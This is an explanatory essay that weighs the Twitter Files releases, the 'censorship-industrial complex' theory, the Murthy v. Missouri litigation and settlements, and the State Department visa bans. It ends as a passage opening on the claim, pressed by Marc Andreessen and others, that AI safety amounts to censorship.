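# The Twitter Files and the Claim That AI Safety Is Censorship

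## What were the Twitter Files, and what did the documents show?

The Twitter Files are a selection of internal documents from Twitter, now X, that a small group of writers published between December 2022 and March 2023. Elon Musk, who had bought the company in October 2022, gave the writers access. They presented the emails, chat logs and screenshots as evidence that Twitter's previous managers had suppressed lawful opinion, mostly conservative, and that the US government had encouraged them. That account grew into the theory of a "censorship-industrial complex", which technology investors and Republican politicians later applied to the limits on what chatbots will say and to the organisations that test AI systems for danger.

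Content moderation is how a platform decides which posts to remove, label, restrict or leave alone. The staff who write and enforce the rules on matters such as fraud, threats, child exploitation and false information are usually called the "trust and safety" team. *The Twitter Files Beyond the Culture Wars* (Malik, 2023) reports that Twitter removed about 4 million tweets in the second half of 2021. Software and contractors make most moderation decisions, and a few executives decide the famous cases.

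Conservatives distrusted this system well before Musk arrived. In October 2020, three weeks before a presidential election, Twitter blocked a newspaper story that damaged Joe Biden's family. In January 2021 it banned Donald Trump, who was still president. *What's actually in the Twitter Files?*, a research brief from the economics podcast Capitalisn't, cites figures from the files showing that between 96 and 99 percent of Twitter staff's political donations went to Democrats in 2018, 2020 and 2022. Twitter also kept the details of enforcement secret, arguing that abusers would exploit them, so outsiders had no good way to check whether it was biased.

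The First Amendment restrains the government, but a private platform may moderate as it likes, even unfairly. Lawyers call informal government pressure on a platform jawboning, which the Knight Institute's *Getting the Facts Straight* (2023) defines as efforts to "persuade, cajole, or strong-arm" companies into changing their policies. Such pressure is lawful unless it becomes coercion. In *O'Handley*, a case about posts that officials had flagged to Twitter, a federal appeals court held that officials may ask a platform to remove someone's speech as long as they do not threaten it with consequences for refusing. The platform itself becomes liable as a "state actor" only in rare cases. The EFF, a digital-rights group, argued in Trump's suit against Twitter that this requires a company to replace its own editorial judgement with the government's. A document could therefore show bad moderation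 without showing a breach of the Constitution, and much of the dispute over the files comes from confusing the two.

### The terms of the release

Musk announced in late November 2022 that he would publish documents on "free speech suppression". The journalist Matt Taibbi posted the first thread on December 2. That evening Musk texted Bari Weiss, a former *New York Times* opinion editor, to ask if she wanted to look at Twitter's archives, as Weiss (2022) recounts in *Our Reporting at Twitter*. Weiss brought a team that included the author Michael Shellenberger, and they worked in a windowless room at headquarters, by her account in Power Line's *Notes on the Twitter Files, cont'd (3)* (2022). Lee Fang of The Intercept, David Zweig, Alex Berenson and Paul Thacker followed. Berenson had a personal stake, since Twitter had once banned him for his posts on Covid vaccines.

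The writers described their terms differently. Taibbi said that he had agreed to "certain conditions" but did not disclose them. Weiss named one condition, that findings appear first on Twitter, and told critics that her team "did not selectively retrieve, or cherry-pick" files, as Fox News reported. Fang accepted no conditions but did not search the archive himself. A lawyer ran the searches he requested over three days, and Fang cautions in *How Twitter Aided the Pentagon's Covert Online Propaganda Campaign* that the results may not have been exhaustive. Taibbi also acknowledged that third parties had carried out his searches. These accounts are hard to reconcile with Musk's promise of "unfettered" access, which Wagner (2022) quotes in *Former Twitter CEO Jack Dorsey defends the company's sale to Elon Musk*. Musk had also said that his aim was to "surface anything bad Twitter has done in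 the past".

Weiss discovered that Jim Baker, Twitter's deputy general counsel and formerly the FBI's top lawyer, had been reviewing the first batches of documents before the writers received them. Musk fired him on December 6.

Jack Dorsey, Twitter's co-founder and former chief executive, urged Musk to publish everything at once. Quartz reported that he wished the files had been released "Wikileaks-style, with many more eyes and interpretations to consider". Dorsey took the blame for past decisions and called the attacks on his former colleagues dangerous. Yoel Roth, the former head of trust and safety, had to leave his home after threats. When Alex Stamos of the Stanford Internet Observatory asked Musk to give academic researchers access, Musk refused and accused Stamos of running "a propaganda platform".

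### The laptop story

On October 14, 2020, the *New York Post* published a story based on emails from a laptop that Hunter Biden, Joe Biden's son, had left at a repair shop. Twitter removed links to the story and stopped users from sending it even in private messages. It also locked the White House press secretary out of her account for sharing the story. Twitter cited its rule against hacked materials. In *The Twitter Files*, Taibbi (2022) published the internal argument that followed. Brandon Borrman, a communications executive, asked, "Can we truthfully claim that this is part of the policy?" Baker advised caution. Several sources told Taibbi that the rule normally required an official finding of a hack, and he found no sign of one.

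Dorsey, who had not known of the decision, reversed it within days and called it a mistake. Roth later also called it a mistake. On this point, the files added detail about an error that Twitter had already admitted.

Musk went much further, concluding that Twitter had acted "under orders from the government". But Taibbi had written in the same thread that "there's no evidence - that I've seen - of any government involvement in the laptop story", a contradiction UnHerd (2022) pointed out at the time. Musk also seized on a message in which a Twitter executive passed on five tweets from "the Biden team" and was told that staff had handled them. The Biden team was then a campaign, and Trump was still president. Four of the five tweets turned out to contain nude images of Hunter Biden, which Twitter's rules prohibited anyway.

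Shellenberger returned to the subject on December 19 with a subtler claim, that the FBI had primed Twitter to distrust the story. The bureau had held the laptop since December 2019. During 2020 it warned platforms to expect a Russian "hack and leak" operation, although the agent Elvis Chan later conceded that it had found no intrusions like those of 2016. On the evening before publication Chan sent Roth ten documents through a secure channel, but the link between those documents and the laptop is inferred from the timing. Roth's email the next day is more useful evidence. He wrote that the story did not clearly break any rule, but that it "feels a lot like a somewhat subtle leak operation". Months of warnings had plausibly shaped that instinct, but this does not show that there was an order to suppress the story, which agents and technology executives denied. Reason (2022), a libertarian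 magazine critical of the FBI, attributed the events in the first thread to incompetence and staff bias against Republicans.

### Visibility filtering

Weiss's first thread, on December 8, was about "visibility filtering", Twitter's term for limiting how widely an account or post appears without removing it. Her screenshots showed a "Trends Blacklist" tag on Jay Bhattacharya, a Stanford professor who opposed Covid lockdowns, a "Search Blacklist" tag on the talk-show host Dan Bongino and a "Do Not Amplify" tag on the activist Charlie Kirk. Two Twitter executives had written in 2018 that the company did not shadow ban users.

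Whether that was a lie depends on the definition of shadow banning. Twitter used the term for making a post impossible for anyone but its author to find, while Weiss used it for any hidden reduction in reach. Twitter's terms of service reserved the right to limit the "distribution or visibility" of content, and Musk had adopted the practice himself under the slogan "freedom of speech, but not freedom of reach". But Twitter did not tell Bhattacharya about the tag on his account, and a general clause in its terms is a poor substitute for notice. Robert Shibley makes the best case on this point in *The 'Twitter Files' have opened the company's censorship decisions to public scrutiny*, published by FIRE, a free-speech organisation. Shibley, who was giving his own opinion, grants that Twitter had the legal right to moderate. He objects that secret throttling changes the public conversation in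 a way that neither speaker nor audience can detect, and that the company can deny.

The charge of political bias is harder to assess, and a handful of screenshots cannot settle it, because Weiss did not disclose how many accounts carried such tags or what share of them belonged to conservatives. One of her screenshots shows that Libs of TikTok, a high-profile conservative account that Twitter had suspended repeatedly, also carried an instruction that moderators take no action without consulting senior executives. That gave the account some protection from ordinary enforcement. Malik cites a 2021 study of millions of tweets in seven countries, in which researchers found that Twitter's algorithms amplified right-wing politicians more than left-wing ones in every country except Germany. This does not refute Weiss, because the ranking software could favor one side while human moderators favored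 the other.

### The ban on Trump

Three threads covered Trump's removal on January 8, 2021, two days after his supporters attacked the Capitol. Trump had posted twice that morning, first promising that his voters would have a "GIANT VOICE" and then saying he would skip Biden's inauguration. The staff who reviewed the posts found no violation. "I think we'd have a hard time saying this is incitement," one wrote. Vijaya Gadde, the head of legal and policy, then suggested that the posts might be coded incitement. Another team came to agree, reading Trump's phrase "American Patriots" as a reference to the rioters. More than 300 employees had signed a letter demanding a ban. Twitter announced the ban the same day, citing the risk of further violence.

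Weiss compared this with Twitter's treatment of other leaders. It had left up a 2018 post in which Iran's supreme leader called Israel a "malignant cancerous tumor", and had not banned Ethiopia's prime minister when he urged citizens to take up arms. The comparison is fair, and Twitter's defenders mostly answer it by pointing to the emergency. The documents show executives searching for a rule that would fit a decision many colleagues already wanted, but contain no sign that any government official took part. When an employee from China warned against censorship, a colleague replied that "censorship by the government is very different from censorship of the government". The colleague was right about constitutional law, but the distinction does little to answer the worry about how much power a few executives held.

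### The FBI's reports and the $3.4 million

Taibbi's thread of December 16 called Twitter an FBI "subsidiary". The bureau and Roth had exchanged more than 150 emails between January 2020 and November 2022. Some were holiday greetings and some concerned active investigations, but many listed tweets that might break Twitter's rules on election misinformation. Some of these tweets were obvious jokes by people with few followers, such as a self-described ballot counter who threatened to ignore the votes of anyone without a mask. Racket News' *Capsule Summaries of all Twitter Files Threads to Date* (2023), Taibbi's index to the series, notes that the FBI's reports affected users on the left as well as the right.

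Twitter could refuse government requests and often did. It acted on about 40 percent of them, according to a figure that the broadcaster Mehdi Hasan put to Taibbi. Critics of the files take this as proof that nobody was giving Twitter orders. The Nation, a left-wing magazine, calls it little comfort to the affected users and emphasizes employees' discomfort. Even Baker, once the FBI's top lawyer, thought it "odd" that its agents were looking for breaches of Twitter's rules. Another employee, discussing Twitter's ability to resist one request, wrote that "our window on that is closing" because government partners were becoming more aggressive.

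A later thread, on events in 2017, bears more directly on Twitter's independence. The company publicly promised to remove content at its "sole discretion", but its internal guidance committed it to removing accounts that US intelligence agencies identified as state-sponsored entities conducting cyber-operations. Twitter was deferring to the state, although the guidance covered foreign operations and not the opinions of Americans.

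Shellenberger published an email in which a Twitter employee reported that the company had collected $3,415,323 from the FBI since October 2019. The email referred to a statutory right of reimbursement. Under the Stored Communications Act, a company that searches for and hands over user data in response to legal process may bill the government for the cost. Musk announced that the government had "paid Twitter millions of dollars to censor info from the public", but the money reimbursed Twitter for answering requests for information and had no connection with removing posts.

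### The military's accounts

Fang's thread of December 20 persuaded even some of the project's harshest critics. In July 2017 an official at US Central Command, which runs American military operations in the Middle East, sent Twitter a list of 52 Arabic-language accounts that "we use to amplify certain messages". Twitter's anti-terrorism filters had been flagging some of them as spam. Staff tagged the accounts the same day to exempt them from those filters. One account promoted US drone strikes in Yemen as accurate, while others attacked Iran or supported US-backed militias in Syria.

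The official had told Twitter that the accounts would disclose that they belonged to the US government. Several later removed that disclosure and posed as ordinary users, one with a face that researchers judged to be AI-generated. By 2020 Twitter's lawyers and Roth were emailing about the problem, while a Twitter representative was assuring Congress that the company worked aggressively against state-backed manipulation. Many of the accounts stayed up until a mass suspension in May 2022.

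*Finally! An Interesting Twitter Files That Appears To Reveal Sketchy Government Behavior*, from the technology-policy blog Techdirt, conceded that the story was real but disputed its emphasis. It argued that the accounts were honestly labelled when Twitter exempted them, and that Twitter's failure was having no check to lift the exemption once the labels disappeared. That is a reasonable account of 2017, but it does not excuse Twitter's conduct after executives knew the labels were gone. The clearest case in the files of Twitter helping the state therefore involved protecting propaganda rather than suppressing speech. The Pentagon ordered a review of its covert online operations in 2022, though according to Lawfare, reporters have since identified newer websites with Pentagon links.

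### Hamilton 68 and the vaccine posts

Hamilton 68 was an online dashboard, run by the Alliance for Securing Democracy, that tracked about 600 accounts it linked to Russian influence. Journalists used it for years as a source for stories about Russian bots. In January 2023 Taibbi published emails in which Roth described reconstructing the secret list of accounts and finding it full of "legitimate right-leaning accounts". Roth wanted to expose the dashboard, but his superiors feared the political consequences and kept quiet. The alliance replied that it had never claimed to track only bots, and that reporters had ignored its published caveats. That is true, but the caveats did little for people on a secret list they could not contest. The episode also conflicts with the series' portrayal of Roth, whom Taibbi elsewhere calls a "chief censor", because here Roth was defending conservative users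 from a false accusation.

The evidence on Covid is mixed. Zweig reported that the Trump administration had pressed Twitter about pandemic rumours that might set off panic buying, and that the Biden administration had pressed it about vaccine sceptics. Biden officials were "very angry" that Twitter had not removed more accounts. Twitter did not fully comply, but it labelled some accurate posts as misleading, including one that displayed the government's own data.

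Taibbi's last two threads, in March 2023, covered the Virality Project, a Stanford-led effort that tracked claims about vaccines and alerted seven platforms through a shared ticketing system. In its emails, the project listed "true stories of vaccine side effects" among the material that platforms might act on. The researchers answered that they did not treat individual true stories as misinformation, only the use of such stories to exaggerate or mislead. That distinction is real but hard to apply quickly, and the project invited the criticism it got by listing true reports for possible action. Taibbi did not show how often platforms acted on its tickets.

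Taibbi also made errors. He wrote that a sister project on the 2020 election had flagged 22 million tweets, when the number was 2,890, and he confused the Center for Internet Security, a non-profit, with CISA, a federal cybersecurity agency. Hasan confronted him about both errors on television. The Nation accepted the corrections but added that the election project acknowledged a partnership with CISA, so the second error weakened the argument less than Hasan suggested.

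### What the selection left out

Taibbi's opening thread said that Twitter had "received and honored" requests from both the Trump White House and the Biden campaign. The series then gave many examples of the latter kind and very few of the former. In December Taibbi reported that he had found no Republican requests in one internal election channel, but said people had told him they existed. At a House hearing in February 2023, a former employee testified that the Trump White House had asked Twitter to remove a tweet by the television personality Chrissy Teigen that insulted the president, and that Twitter had declined. Former employees told *Rolling Stone* that Twitter received so many Republican requests that it kept a database of them.

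Taibbi thought the press made too much of the Teigen story. In response, he published a list of 354 accounts that Senator Angus King's side wanted removed, and a letter from a Republican official at the State Department about 14 more. He had a point, since one refused request matters little next to thousands of official reports. Nobody outside the company could count the requests by party, though Musk could have made that possible.

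### Twitter's lawyers answer

In 2022 a judge dismissed Trump's lawsuit against Twitter over his ban. In May 2023 his lawyers tried to reopen the case, citing the files as new evidence. Twitter, by then owned by Musk, opposed them. Its lawyers told the court that the FBI's emails contained no "specific government demand to remove content", let alone a threat, as CNN (2023) reported that June. They said that the FBI's reports of tweets were advisory and that staff had reviewed each one under Twitter's own rules. They also said that the reimbursement was for processing legal requests, and argued that $3 million was too little to buy influence over a company worth about $30 billion. Techdirt's *Twitter Admits in Court Filing* quoted the filing at length.

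The filing is strong evidence, but Techdirt went slightly too far in treating it as a confession, because Twitter was the defendant and stood to gain from denying state involvement. Still, lawyers face penalties for misstating a record to a judge, and these lawyers were contradicting their client's owner. They also had to show only that officials had not coerced Twitter into acting against Trump and his fellow plaintiffs, which leaves open whether so much contact between a police agency and a platform is healthy. Other plaintiffs took the question of government pressure to court in *Murthy v. Missouri*.

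### Which findings stood

Several findings hold up after every correction. Twitter blocked a legitimate news story for a reason its own staff doubted, limited the reach of named users without telling them, improvised its reasons for banning a president, and protected covert military accounts. It also kept silent about a dashboard it believed to be false. FBI agents did spend time reporting jokes. *The Wall Street Journal*'s editorial board praised the release for exposing intelligence officials' influence on elections, and *The Nation* feared what a future president might do with the same channels. Both concerns had a real basis. Charlie Warzel of *The Atlantic* called the first threads "sloppy, anecdotal, devoid of context" but still thought they showed the platforms' immense power.

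Most of the claims that proved wrong were claims of state censorship. The documents show no government order on the laptop story and no payment for removing posts, and the Biden campaign could not have violated the First Amendment in 2020 because it was not the government. Musk made or spread the opposite claim on all three points, and his claim about the laptop contradicted what the writer he had chosen had plainly said.

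Whether Twitter's moderation as a whole was biased against conservatives remains unknown. To find out, a researcher would need a random sample of decisions, the politics of the users affected, and some measure of how often each political group broke the rules. Missing data also makes it impossible to judge how much official requests changed staff's decisions. Musk had the data needed to study both questions, but he gave the writers search results instead.

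## Was there a "censorship-industrial complex", and what did the theory change?

On March 9, 2023, Matt Taibbi and Michael Shellenberger told a House subcommittee that Twitter was one part of a much larger system. The files had shown federal agencies, universities and non-profits sending the company lists of suspect posts and accounts. The two writers argued that these groups worked together, with public money, to silence lawful speech, an arrangement they called a "censorship-industrial complex". The phrase echoes President Eisenhower's 1961 warning about the "military-industrial complex".

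### Censorship by proxy

That morning, Taibbi posted his statement as a thread, *Twitter Files: Statement to Congress*. He had come to see Twitter as "more like a partner to government" than an independent power. Twitter met regularly with the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), and it had a formal system for reports from agencies as varied as the Treasury and local police. But most requests came from outside government, so Taibbi's complex also included non-profits such as the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab, which studies disinformation, and news organisations whose bad headlines Twitter feared. InfluenceWatch's *The Twitter Files* quotes his testimony to the subcommittee that for every agency scanning Twitter, perhaps 20 "quasi-private entities" were doing the same.

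Taibbi himself raised the objection that researchers and reporters who urge a platform to remove falsehoods are exercising their own freedom of speech. He answered that "these campaigns are taxpayer-funded".

Shellenberger (2023) gave the sums in *The Censorship Industrial Complex*, his written testimony to the same hearing. He counted at least 64 National Science Foundation grants since January 2021, worth $31.8 million, for research on countering misinformation. The Pentagon also awarded nearly $7 million in 2021 to Graphika, a company that analyses social networks. In his account, researchers drew up "blacklists of disfavored people" and pressed platforms to act on them, while officials threatened the companies' protection under Section 230, the law that shields platforms from liability for what their users post.

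Shellenberger gave the legal argument more fully that November in *The Censorship-Industrial Complex, Part 2* (2023). He accepted that platforms may moderate as they like, but the Supreme Court has held that the government may not "induce, encourage or promote" private persons to do what the Constitution forbids it to do. On this view, if a company that depends on Congress for its legal immunity removes a post because a publicly funded group asked it to, the state has censored the author by proxy, and the author may never find out. The absence of a written order from the files does not refute this argument. But the argument does require that official pressure or money changed what the platforms did, and the files were poor evidence of that.

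In March Shellenberger said he did not know how much of the activity was coordinated beyond what he could document. By November he told the subcommittee that agencies, contractors and platforms had "conspired to censor" Americans, with CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, at the centre. His new evidence was a whistleblower's documents from the Cyber Threat Intelligence League, a volunteer group that had tracked anti-lockdown slogans such as "we won't stay home" in 2020. One member told him the league had nothing to do with the government, although CISA's director had publicly announced a partnership with it.

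### From Benz to Congress

Much of this came from Mike Benz, who had been the State Department official responsible for internet policy for about two months at the end of Trump's first term. In April 2022 he launched the Foundation for Freedom Online, a website with a handful of contributors that has since turned to AI safety. The same month, the Biden administration announced a Disinformation Governance Board inside DHS. The board never met, and its head, Nina Jankowicz, resigned after three weeks, citing threats. But its name did lasting damage because it sounded like the censorship office Benz was describing.

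Margot Cleveland gave the theory its familiar name and history in The Federalist's *How Trump Derangement Gave Birth To The Censorship-Industrial Complex* (February 2023). Cleveland argued that Trump won in 2016 by using social media to get past a hostile press. In this account, Democrats and their allies could not admit that they had lost control of the news, so they blamed "disinformation" and built institutions to suppress it.

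On March 2, a week before the hearing, Taibbi joined a live audio discussion on Twitter, and Benz introduced himself. Benz then spoke mainly about Renée DiResta, who was research manager of the Stanford Internet Observatory at the time. He told Taibbi that he had "all of the missing pieces of the puzzle" and that a Stanford-led project had "censored 22 million tweets". DiResta released the audio and a transcript in August 2026, *Matt Taibbi and Mike Benz* (2026). Benz sat behind the two witnesses when they testified. Shellenberger later said of Benz's work, "I used a bunch of it in my testimony."

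In *When Matt Taibbi Met Mike Benz*, DiResta calls this conversation the origin of the theory. That overstates its role, since Cleveland's article and the foundation's first reports came earlier. The recording is better evidence for the source of one number that Taibbi repeated to Congress a week later as the project's own data.

MIT Technology Review and Type Investigations, a non-profit newsroom, spent nine months tracing how the idea spread and published the results in August 2026. They found nearly 30,000 Twitter posts about the "censorship industry" or "censorship-industrial complex" between September 2011 and March 2026, peaking in March 2023. The posts came from 13,475 accounts, 71 percent of which had posted or reposted on the subject only once. Benz had done so more than 440 times, far more than anyone else they examined.

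These counts have limits, most of which the reporters state. X caps its search results, so the reporters could count only the posts they managed to archive. They also collected the timelines of people they already knew to be active, including Benz, which probably exaggerates the dominance of a few accounts. They disclosed that one of them had once worked on projects funded by the State Department and the aid agency USAID, both of which Benz had attacked. Counting posts can establish who promoted an idea, but not whether it is true. Taibbi replied that he had defended censored people on the left as well as the right. John Solomon, a conservative journalist who says he used the phrase as early as 2021, rejected the label of conspiracy theory, saying of federally encouraged censorship that "it happened."

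The investigation also covers Benz's past. NBC News reported in 2023 that he had posted white-identity and antisemitic material under the name Frame Game. Benz, who identifies as Jewish, said that he had contributed "in a very limited manner" to a project meant to reduce hatred of Jews. None of this bears on whether officials censored anyone, but Frame Game had used "censorship" for almost any form of moderation, and Benz's foundation later used the word just as broadly. One of its targets was *Cat Park*, a State Department-funded game that teaches teenagers to recognise propaganda and had been played by about 100,000 people.

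### The 22 million tweets

The project Benz described was the Election Integrity Partnership. Four research groups formed it in the summer of 2020: the Stanford Internet Observatory, the University of Washington, Graphika and the Atlantic Council's lab. They looked for false claims about how to vote and about the election result, and reported some to platforms. Taibbi wrote in his thread that the partnership "succeeded in getting nearly 22 million tweets labeled".

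The partnership flagged 2,890 tweets as possible violations of Twitter's rules, according to the Stanford Internet Observatory's *Background on the SIO's Projects on Social Media* (2023). Taibbi's larger figure came from a count made after the election, when the researchers added up the tweets that had carried the most viral rumours and arrived at 21,897,364. That count measured how widely the rumours had spread, not how many tweets the partnership had flagged. Even the smaller number overstates the effect. Platforms acted on 35 percent of the links that the partnership flagged, according to a figure from DiResta that Taibbi quoted in the same thread, and some of those actions were only labels.

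When quoting Twitter staff, Taibbi added an "A" in brackets to the initials "CIS", confusing the Center for Internet Security with CISA. When Hasan raised this in their interview on April 6, 2023, Taibbi admitted the error and deleted the post. He also deleted a claim that Stanford had set up the partnership to replace the Disinformation Governance Board, which did not exist until two years later. Stacey Plaskett, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, listed these errors in a letter published by the House Judiciary Committee Democrats (2023). She asked Taibbi to correct the record and pointed out that perjury carries up to five years in prison, a heavy-handed way to treat a journalist's mistakes. DiResta says Taibbi has never corrected the 22 million figure.

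The evidence of government funding is also weaker than it looked. According to Plaskett's letter, the partnership had not applied for any federal grant by the time of the 2020 election. The observatory's only government funding was a five-year grant of $748,437, won in 2021, which it says it did not spend on studying that election or on its later vaccine project. Other members of the partnership had received government money for other work, so this clears Stanford more fully than it clears the group. Shellenberger's list of science grants includes a University of Michigan tool to help flag posts, but also a Temple University project to help local newsrooms communicate with their readers.

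Techdirt's *Mehdi Hasan Dismantles The Entire Foundation Of The Twitter Files* argues that these errors were fatal because the whole theory rested on them. Fang, in *MSNBC's Mehdi Hasan Gets Basic Facts Wrong on DHS Content Moderation Partnership*, answers that the researchers did work with CISA, whatever the initials in one email meant. Fang has a point, since Alex Stamos, who ran the observatory, had said that the partnership would "fill the gaps" in what the government could do, and the law limits the government's power to police speech for good reason. The observatory replies that the reports it analysed came from state and local election officials through an information-sharing centre, and that CISA never asked it to have a post removed. The relationship was close enough to deserve scrutiny, but a few thousand reports, about a third of which led to any action, do not amount to mass censorship,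 and nobody has produced an instruction from CISA to the researchers.

### *Murthy v. Missouri*

The best evidence of government pressure came from a lawsuit, not from Twitter's archive. Missouri and Louisiana sued the Biden administration in May 2022. Five social media users joined them, including Jay Bhattacharya, the Stanford professor whose account Twitter had secretly restricted. Judge Terry Doughty gave them wide access to government records and in July 2023 ordered officials to stop pressing platforms to suppress protected speech.

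Doughty found that the White House put "unrelenting pressure" on the companies. Facebook told officials it was reducing the reach of posts that discouraged vaccination even when they did "not contain actionable misinformation". After President Biden accused platforms of "killing people", Facebook wrote that it was "keen to find a way to deescalate". The Missouri Attorney General's *Missouri Leads In First Amendment Victory* quotes these passages, which come much closer to coercion than the FBI's emails to Twitter did. The appeals court narrowed the order but agreed that some officials had coerced or significantly encouraged the platforms, which legally made the platforms' decisions acts of the state.

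In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the US Supreme Court reversed that decision by six votes to three. Justice Amy Coney Barrett's opinion held that the plaintiffs lacked standing, which requires an injury that the defendant caused and that a court can remedy. Because they wanted an order about future conduct, they had to show a substantial risk that a platform would soon restrict one of them in response to a government defendant. The Court treated past restrictions only as evidence of that risk.

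The platforms in Murthy v. Missouri had begun restricting the plaintiffs' Covid posts before the disputed messages started, and they had their own reasons. Jim Hoft, who runs a news website, blamed the FBI for a restriction Twitter imposed under its rule against sharing intimate images without consent. Jill Hines, a health activist, had the strongest claim, but Facebook had acted against her before almost all of its contacts with the White House, and those contacts had become much less frequent by the time she sued. The Supreme Court accepted that officials "played a role in at least some" moderation choices, but said that many of the factual findings by Terry Doughty, the district judge, appeared to be "clearly erroneous". It did not decide whether anyone had violated the First Amendment.

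Justice Samuel Alito, joined by two colleagues, would have let Hines's suit proceed because Facebook was still restricting her when she sued. He called the officials' conduct "blatantly unconstitutional", in a passage that National Review reproduces. He considered it subtler than the conduct in *NRA v. Vullo*, a case from the same term about a New York regulator who had pressured insurers, but "no less coercive". He warned that officials would conclude that a sophisticated enough campaign "may get by".

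In *Two Excellent Opinions in Murthy v. Missouri*, a law professor wrote on The Volokh Conspiracy that Barrett was right about standing and Alito was right about how the administration had treated Facebook. That seems the fairest reading. The ruling doesn't prove that the pressure was lawful, because broad, informal pressure is very hard to challenge when plaintiffs must trace their restrictions to particular officials. It still weakens the larger theory, which asserts the same causal link that these plaintiffs failed to establish, even with far better access to official records than any journalist.

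### A settlement between allies

The ruling sent the case back to Doughty, who allowed the plaintiffs to look for more evidence. The defendant, the federal government, then took the plaintiffs' side. On January 20, 2025, the first day of his second term, Trump signed an order on "Restoring Freedom of Speech and Ending Federal Censorship". In it he declared that the previous administration had "trampled free speech rights" and told the attorney general to investigate. Bhattacharya dropped out of the lawsuit to become director of the National Institutes of Health, one of the agencies he had been suing.

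On March 23, 2026, the two sides signed a *Consent Decree*, to be entered by the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Louisiana. It bars the Surgeon General, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and CISA for ten years from threatening five named social media services with punishment to make them suppress the plaintiffs' posts. The decree does not protect anyone else's posts, and it leaves the agencies free to tell platforms that a post is false, so most of the flagging that began the dispute could continue.

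Missouri's attorney general announced that the decree "acknowledges" that the Biden administration censored posts about Covid, the 2020 election and Hunter Biden's laptop. But the decree states only that the plaintiffs alleged this, and it specifies that nothing in it counts as an admission. DiResta (2026), in *What the Murthy v. Missouri and Daily Wire Consent Decrees Do—and Don't—Establish*, points out that two of those three subjects predate Biden's presidency. DiResta is a party to the wider dispute, but the decree's wording supports her reading. On the other side, the Brownstone Institute's *A Free Speech Victory, Sort of* also played down the decree, calling the government's concessions "decorative".

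A second settlement, with the State Department, followed in April. The Daily Wire and The Federalist, both conservative outlets, had sued over the department's support for NewsGuard and the Global Disinformation Index, which rate the reliability of news sites and had rated them poorly. NewsGuard said none of the department's money had paid for its ratings of American media. The plaintiffs replied that the government was still responsible because it had promoted the company. This was the most direct form of the theory's argument about funding, and the settlement means no court will rule on it in that case.

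### What the campaign closed

By then the theory had already had considerable effects. Jim Jordan, the subcommittee's chairman, requested documents from Stanford the day after the March 2023 hearing and subpoenaed them in April. According to DiResta, the partnership's leaders gave dozens of hours of testimony and fought two lawsuits, and Stanford's legal costs reached seven figures. The university began winding down the observatory in the summer of 2024. Clare Melford, who runs the Global Disinformation Index, told Type Investigations that a subpoena "can be financially crippling—and that's the point".

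Congress voted in late 2024 to defund the State Department's Global Engagement Center, which countered foreign propaganda. The department closed a smaller successor office in April 2025, and Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced the closure in an interview with Benz. "We ended government-sponsored censorship in the United States," Rubio said. A few months later, someone used AI to impersonate Rubio in messages to lawmakers and diplomats, and a former employee noted that the department had already fired the people who worked on deepfakes.

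Type Investigations also credits Benz with helping to destroy USAID. Elon Musk, who led the administration's cost-cutting effort, first posted about the agency after Benz attacked it on Joe Rogan's podcast in December 2024. The timing suggests that Benz may have influenced Musk, but the administration also objected to the agency's spending and values, and might well have closed it without Benz. By mid-2026, Benz was reportedly working for the government inside what remained of USAID, investigating the wrongdoing he had long alleged.

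The campaign then moved abroad. A former State Department official, speaking anonymously, told Type Investigations that Vice President JD Vance had asked for examples of European censorship on social media. The official said the team found fewer than ten removals from X, all connected with investigations of violent extremism. Vance's office pointed to earlier denials that he had ordered such a report.

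### The visa bans

In May 2025 the State Department announced a visa policy aimed at foreigners whom it held responsible for censoring Americans. The policy authorised investigations of people who worked in fact-checking, content moderation, and trust and safety, but, as Ars Technica's *Judge* (2026) notes, it did not require officers to refuse anyone a visa. On December 23, after the European Union fined X €120 million, Rubio barred five Europeans from the country, calling them "agents of the censorship-industrial complex". They included Melford and Imran Ahmed, the British head of the Center for Countering Digital Hate and a legal permanent resident of the United States. Two days later, a judge temporarily stopped the government from detaining or deporting Ahmed, according to Yang's *Judge Blocks Trump Admin From Deporting Activist Under Visa Ban* (2025).

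Critics say that the campaign now practices the censorship it claims to oppose. Jankowicz told Type Investigations that those who accuse others of censorship are "now perpetuating" it, and David Kaye, a former UN rapporteur on free speech, said that Americans face their most substantial censorship in about a century. The administration says that it is undoing the real abuse. White House spokesman Kush Desai told The Daily Signal that the Biden administration's pressure on social media companies was among its "most egregious acts of corruption". Poynter (2026) reported that the government's lawyer argued in court that the visa policy punished actions, not words, because its targets had worked for or with foreign governments. The researchers' lawyers denied that the five had done such work.

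Chief Judge James Boasberg sided with the researchers on July 14, 2026, and suspended the policy while their case continues. He accepted that the government may have a legitimate interest in keeping out foreign officials who censor Americans. But the policy reached academics and fact-checkers, and it penalised only those who wanted more moderation. He wrote that the government "presses its enforcement thumb against one side of the scale". The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Trump Cannot Use Immigration Law to Silence Technology Researchers*, written from the plaintiffs' side, says some foreign researchers had already narrowed or stopped their work for fear of losing a visa.

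The critics' charge fits some parts of the campaign better than others. No researcher has a right to a federal grant, and closing the government's own propaganda-tracking office silenced no one, even if the decision was unwise. Subpoenas are a harder case because Congress is entitled to investigate how agencies deal with platforms, but the cost of answering can shut down lawful research. The visa policy fits the charge best. Shellenberger had told Congress that the state must not silence lawful opinion by pressuring private companies, and with this policy the State Department threatened speakers directly.

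## How did the charge of censorship come to be made against AI safety?

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, two days before Taibbi posted the first Twitter Files thread. On December 3 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen tweeted that "AI regulation", "AI ethics", "AI safety" and "AI censorship" were "the same thing". Two minutes later he added, "Censoring AI = censoring people." Global Nerdy's *Marc Andreessen's bad AI take* reproduces the first post and The Intercept's account of both posts.

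The dates do not show that the files prompted the post, and Andreessen could easily have written it if Taibbi had published nothing. According to The Intercept, Andreessen had spent several days sharing ChatGPT's more entertaining answers and was reacting to people who criticised the program for biased and harmful ones. He also already knew the arguments over moderation well. He sat on Facebook's board, and his firm, Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), had put $400 million into Musk's purchase of Twitter.

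The Intercept replied that, by this reasoning, food inspectors who keep tainted meat out of your fridge are censors too. The comparison is only partly fair, since a chatbot produces text, and most people would consider at least some limits on text to be censorship. But Andreessen's terms cover very different things. A law against using software to reject job applicants by race is AI regulation, but it doesn't restrict what anyone may say.

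### Musk and "woke" AI

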